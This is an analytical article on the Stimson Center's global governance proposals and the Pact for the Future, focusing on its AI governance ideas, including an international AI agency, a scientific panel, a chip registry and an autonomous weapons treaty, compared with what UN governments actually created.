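Ponzio's main criticism was that most of the pact's 56 actions lacked timelines and progress indicators. Governments had scheduled only a leaders' review in September 2028 for the pact as a whole. In 2021 his team had wanted measurable commitments, annual reports and a monitoring body. He now proposed a "Pact Plus" of further reforms and suggested using the 2028 review to begin revising the UN Charter.

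### The case against large reform packages

The lack of deadlines is part of a wider objection to negotiating so much at once. *The Pact for the Future*, a commentary from the South African research institute SAIIA, points out that the pact is not legally binding and has no comprehensive means of enforcement. Rigg (2024), in *Summit of the Future success or tepid failure*, called the summit both "revolutionary and wildly insufficient". Some vagueness is almost unavoidable when every government must accept every paragraph, because negotiators tend to soften whatever any of them strongly opposes. A longer agenda gives each government more to oppose.

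Russia lost the vote on its amendment. According to Ponzio, it also worked at times with a group led by Pakistan and Cuba to weaken commitments on climate and human rights. The package did not produce the promised breakthrough on the Security Council. Leaders acknowledged a historical injustice against Africa and supported work towards a single model for reform, but they did not agree on new seats. In 2026 Ponzio's programme was still recommending ways to get governments to begin negotiating over a written text.

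Some evidence also supports the bargaining argument. Adonia Ayebare, the Ugandan ambassador who chaired the G77 group of developing countries, said the group had "made gains" on debt and on the principle that countries have different responsibilities. Ponzio considered the group's support in the last weeks noteworthy. This looks like the kind of trade his team had in mind in 2021, in which gains on finance make it easier for states to accept the rest of a package.

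Critics also worry about reform fatigue. Petcu, one of the report's authors, had used the same worry to argue for the summit, warning in June 2021 of "consultation-without-action fatigue", according to Democracy Without Borders' *Stimson Center promotes a World Summit on Inclusive Global Governance* (2021). After the summit, a commentator in Daily Sabah's *Pact for the Future a promising vision or another empty promise* complained that summits had become a ritual of commitments without action.

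In the podcast, co-host Viola Gienger told Ponzio that the pact sounded like "a lot of process" and asked what would change. He replied that since the 2015 Paris climate agreement, expected warming had fallen from 4.3 degrees to between 2.5 and 2.7. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the Paris agreement has governments submit national plans and take stock of progress every five years, and most of the pact's actions have nothing similar.

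The 2005 summit is a better precedent for him. Its peacebuilding and human rights reforms also needed months of further negotiation, and governments completed them by March 2006. On this view, it is fair to judge the pact by what governments do afterwards.

Ponzio's programme has tried to apply that test. The Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* (2026) tracks 452 indicators under 40 of the 56 actions and reports some progress on more than half. The think tank is thus doing monitoring that its 2021 plan assigned to the UN Secretariat. But "some progress" is a weak standard, and the assessment comes from an organisation that campaigned for the summit. Money for carrying out the pact is also shrinking. Development aid fell by 23.1 per cent between 2024 and 2025, and the UN is short of cash. The programme replies to critics that the pact proves governments can still reach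 broad agreement and that some of the follow-up is producing results. The first point is fair, but the 2021 plan called for agreement on commitments with deadlines, which most of the pact's actions lacked when leaders adopted it.

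## Artificial intelligence in the 2021 report and in Ponzio's later proposals

*Beyond UN75* mentions artificial intelligence (AI) by name only twice. In the chapter on threats to international cooperation, the Stimson Center team wrote that AI, cyber operations and autonomous systems could worsen nuclear dangers by raising "the possibility of miscalculation or judgement error in times of tension". The other mention is in the first annex, where one sentence records that roundtable participants wanted international law to develop faster in several fields, including the sea, space and new technologies, with AI and internet governance given as examples. This idea is not among the report's own recommendations.

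Beyond UN75 warned that automation could displace more than 100 million workers in eight of the world's largest economies, and that these people might need new jobs by 2030. This passage comes close to discussing AI but does not name it as a cause. The report recommended education and social protection, which would help workers whatever technology had replaced them.

Beyond UN75 makes no recommendations on AI and proposes no institution to govern it. The digital chapter does not mention AI, even in its closing warning about new technologies. Commitment 7 does not mention AI either, which may partly explain the omission. But AI was already on the international agenda. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, had published AI principles in 2019, and Guterres suggested AI as a subject for the Global Digital Compact three months after the Stimson report appeared.

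### An agency and a scientific panel

By 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, Ponzio's programme had made AI one of its main subjects. He wrote the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023* with Nudhara Yusuf and two other colleagues for the Doha Forum, an annual policy conference in Qatar. Half of its proposals concerned AI and related technology, and half concerned peacebuilding. The dangers it described ranged from automated disinformation to failures that could cause "global catastrophic risks and extinction".

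*Beyond UN75* described two obstacles to regulating AI. Countries had no common baseline for rules, and regulators knew much less about the technology than the companies did. The report argued against leaving companies to regulate themselves. It called for a global framework with shared principles, human rights safeguards and audits, and for governments to ban or suspend AI that broke international human rights law until adequate safeguards existed.

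An International Artificial Intelligence Agency, or IA2, would support this framework. It would have five tasks:

- drawing attention and money to AI regulation
- advising on AI initiatives in the General Assembly and the Security Council
- monitoring companies' safeguards and reporting on whether they complied with emerging international rules
- helping states and regional bodies to use AI for development
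- sharing lessons between national and regional AI programmes.

Only the monitoring task involves supervising anyone. The rest is advocacy, advice and coordination.

The model for the proposed agency was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Guterres had suggested the same model for a UN AI office in June 2023, but the Stimson Center team argued that a full agency would have more capacity and authority than a small office. The team acknowledged that the comparison had limits. Nuclear inspectors can detect radiation and install cameras and sensors at known sites, and they usually find out if a government blocks this equipment. AI gives off no such signal, and even inspectors with full access to a system might be unable to work out why it had produced a particular answer, which the team called the "black-box problem".

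These differences weaken the proposal more than the paper acknowledges. The IAEA can inspect because states have accepted legal duties to let it in, and its board can report violations to the UN Security Council. The description of IA2 includes no duty to admit inspectors, no penalty for refusing them, and no explanation of which states would join or how they would vote. The proposal refers to "regulating technology", but the powers it lists stop at monitoring and reporting. A critical report could embarrass a company or prompt a government to act, but the agency could not force either to change course.

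A second body, the Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel, would supply the technical knowledge by publishing broad assessments and answering policymakers' questions quickly. It was modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The proposed members were leading researchers, including some who had warned about AI's risks, and people from industry, including owners of information infrastructure. The list included no governments, despite the panel's name.

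Companies hold much of the relevant knowledge, which is a good reason to include them. But they would also be assessing products they sell, and the proposal has no rule on conflicts of interest.

### Autonomous weapons

The 2021 report gave the nuclear concern one sentence, but in 2023 Ponzio and his colleagues developed it into a specific proposal. They called for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. At a minimum, the treaty would prohibit any nuclear weapon system from doing this. They thought even rival powers had an interest in such a ban, because a faulty algorithm could start a nuclear exchange that nobody wanted.

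For other autonomous weapons, they proposed a "digital advocate", a part of the software that would direct the weapon to follow international humanitarian law, which protects civilians in war. If an armed drone lost contact with its operators but had instructions to continue its mission, the digital advocate would have to stop it from carrying out an unlawful attack. While the operators were still in contact, it could warn them that an order was likely to break the law. The authors expected governments to keep the rest of a weapon's code secret, but hoped they would share this part to build trust.

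The warning function is the more convincing of the two. To judge whether an attack is lawful, a soldier may have to recognise that someone is surrendering, or decide whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. A main reason for opposing autonomous weapons is doubt that machines can make such judgements, and the digital advocate would have to make them too. Sharing the code would not be enough for rivals to trust the system, because they could not easily confirm that the weapons in the field were running it.

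A year later, the treaty recommendation no longer mentioned digital advocates. In the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024*, Ponzio, Yusuf and two new co-authors called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force and suggested that the General Assembly negotiate the treaty. They also showed how governments had weakened the language on military AI while drafting the Pact for the Future. The earliest draft committed states to developing norms for the design and use of military AI, but by the third revision they would only "identify and address" the risks.

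### Chips and shared access

Ponzio argued more broadly for new international institutions in a March 2024 Project Syndicate article. In the September report, his team expanded IA2's proposed role. The agency would work with the World Trade Organization and the G20 as well as the UN, help countries combat disinformation made with AI, and keep an AI Chip Registry so that it could report on "compute", the processing power used to develop and run AI systems.

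The registry could solve part of the inspection problem. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so a record of who holds them would give inspectors something physical to track. The Stimson Center team did not make this argument. It repeated from 2023 that AI has no "clear physical marker", and did not explain who would have to register chips or how the agency would check the entries. A registry would also show only where the chips were, so inspectors would need further access to learn how they were being used.

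The team replaced its own name for the scientific panel with the one in the draft Global Digital Compact, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It wanted the panel to be a subsidiary of IA2 so that a policy body could act on the findings quickly. This might make the research more useful, but it could also put pressure on the scientists if they criticized the agency that gave them administrative support.

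The new idea in 2024 was the Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them, mainly in developing countries. It was modeled on Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. A health ministry that needed a diagnostic tool in a local language, for example, could ask the Collaborative to obtain one from a leading company and adapt it with local businesses and charities.

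The plan addressed a gap, since Ponzio's other AI bodies would do more to monitor the technology than to share it. However, AI is harder to hand over than a vaccine. The ministry would need computers, reliable electricity and regular updates for as long as it used the tool, and the proposal has no budget for the first purchase or these later costs.

| Proposed body | Main work | Members | Model | Powers |
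|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Artificial Intelligence Agency (2023, expanded in 2024) | Monitoring company safeguards and, from 2024, computing power; advice and coordination | Not specified | IAEA | Monitoring and reporting, with no penalties |
| Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel (2023) | Assessments and technical answers for policymakers | Researchers and people from industry | IPCC | Advice only |
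| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as a subsidiary of IA2 (2024) | Continual assessment of AI's abilities and effects | Scientists and other stakeholders | IPCC | Advice only |
| Frontier AI Collaborative (2024) | Obtaining AI systems and distributing them in developing countries | Governments and companies, working with local partners | Gavi and the Global Fund | None over states or companies |

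The same report describes its development proposals as focused less on adding institutions than on strengthening existing ones or ideas that governments were already considering. The scientific panel fits this description because it was already in the draft compact, but IA2 and the Collaborative would both have been new.

### What governments created

In the Global Digital Compact, governments agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance within the UN, but they did not agree to create a regulator. The panel would assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and the Dialogue would bring governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. Governments also asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary funding to help developing countries build AI skills and capacity.

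They left the details to later negotiations, which Costa Rica and Spain led. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the result as resolution 79/325. The panel has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they produce a summary report meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel held its first meeting in March 2026. The resolution scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027.

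The UN panel is close to what Ponzio's team proposed in 2023. Both designs rely on individual experts and include a regular scientific assessment, an idea taken from the IPCC. The UN version has clearer rules on membership, but it has no agency above it to act on its findings. It also covers only non-military uses of AI, so it excludes the nuclear risk that was the original reason *Beyond UN75* discussed AI.

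The resemblance is weak evidence that the team influenced the UN, because Canada and France had proposed an international panel on AI, inspired by the IPCC, in 2018. The Stimson Center reports a more direct connection. A civil society coalition on AI, formed at the UN's Nairobi conference in May 2024, took part in consultations on the UN panel, and Ponzio's team had held a roundtable on the coalition's work at the same conference. This shows that people in his network had access to the process, but not that they changed its outcome.

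The UN has created nothing like IA2 or the chip registry. Guterres's advisory body on AI considered an agency in 2024 and decided not to recommend one at that stage. It thought governments might need a stronger institution, with powers of verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious.

### The debate over a global AI agency

Ryan Nabil, a technology policy researcher, has argued that governments should update existing international bodies instead of founding a single AI agency. AI raises different problems in aviation, health and finance, and international organisations with expertise in each field already exist. They could revise their rules before diplomats finished negotiating a new agency's charter. IA2 might also duplicate work at the UN, where the ITU, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and the Human Rights Council all deal with AI.

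Ponzio and his colleagues partly answered this by presenting IA2 as a way to coordinate the expertise scattered across these bodies, and they wanted the scientific panel to draw on it. A stronger reply is that a company can sell the same general-purpose model to an airline, a hospital and a bank, and no single one of their regulators would be responsible for a dangerous flaw in it.

Nabil's argument is therefore persuasive for most uses of AI but less so for the most capable general models. This suggests a smaller agency than IA2, one that would monitor these models and leave most of the advice and coordination to others.

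Opposition from the United States is a more immediate obstacle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so an agency that the United States refused to admit could not inspect much of the most important work.

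The Stimson Center team warned in 2023 that the United States and China might act alone or start an arms race instead of accepting common rules. For autonomous weapons, it argued that most of the world can pressure the largest powers by adopting a norm without them. It cited the treaty on cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller explosives. That treaty has led to the destruction of large stockpiles and, in the team's view, has begun to affect how wars are fought.

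This works less well for an inspection agency. States can give up their own cluster bombs whether or not the United States joins them, but they cannot open an American laboratory to inspectors. They do have some influence through trade. If they wrote the panel's findings into their own laws, American companies would have to comply to sell in those countries.

Critics also doubt that advisory bodies can do much, since neither the panel nor the Dialogue can bind a company or a government. Defenders usually cite the IPCC, which cannot bind anyone either. Its first assessment, in 1990, gave governments a common account of the science, and two years later they adopted the UN climate convention. Agreeing on the facts did not make governments cut emissions quickly, but negotiating a treaty would have been much harder without that agreement.

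This approach may be harder to apply to AI than to climate. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, while AI researchers often depend on companies for access to the newest systems and for information about how they were trained. The panel has no power to demand either. AI also changes faster than the climate. Ponzio's team wanted scientists who could answer governments' questions quickly and assess AI continually, but a yearly report can miss several generations of models.
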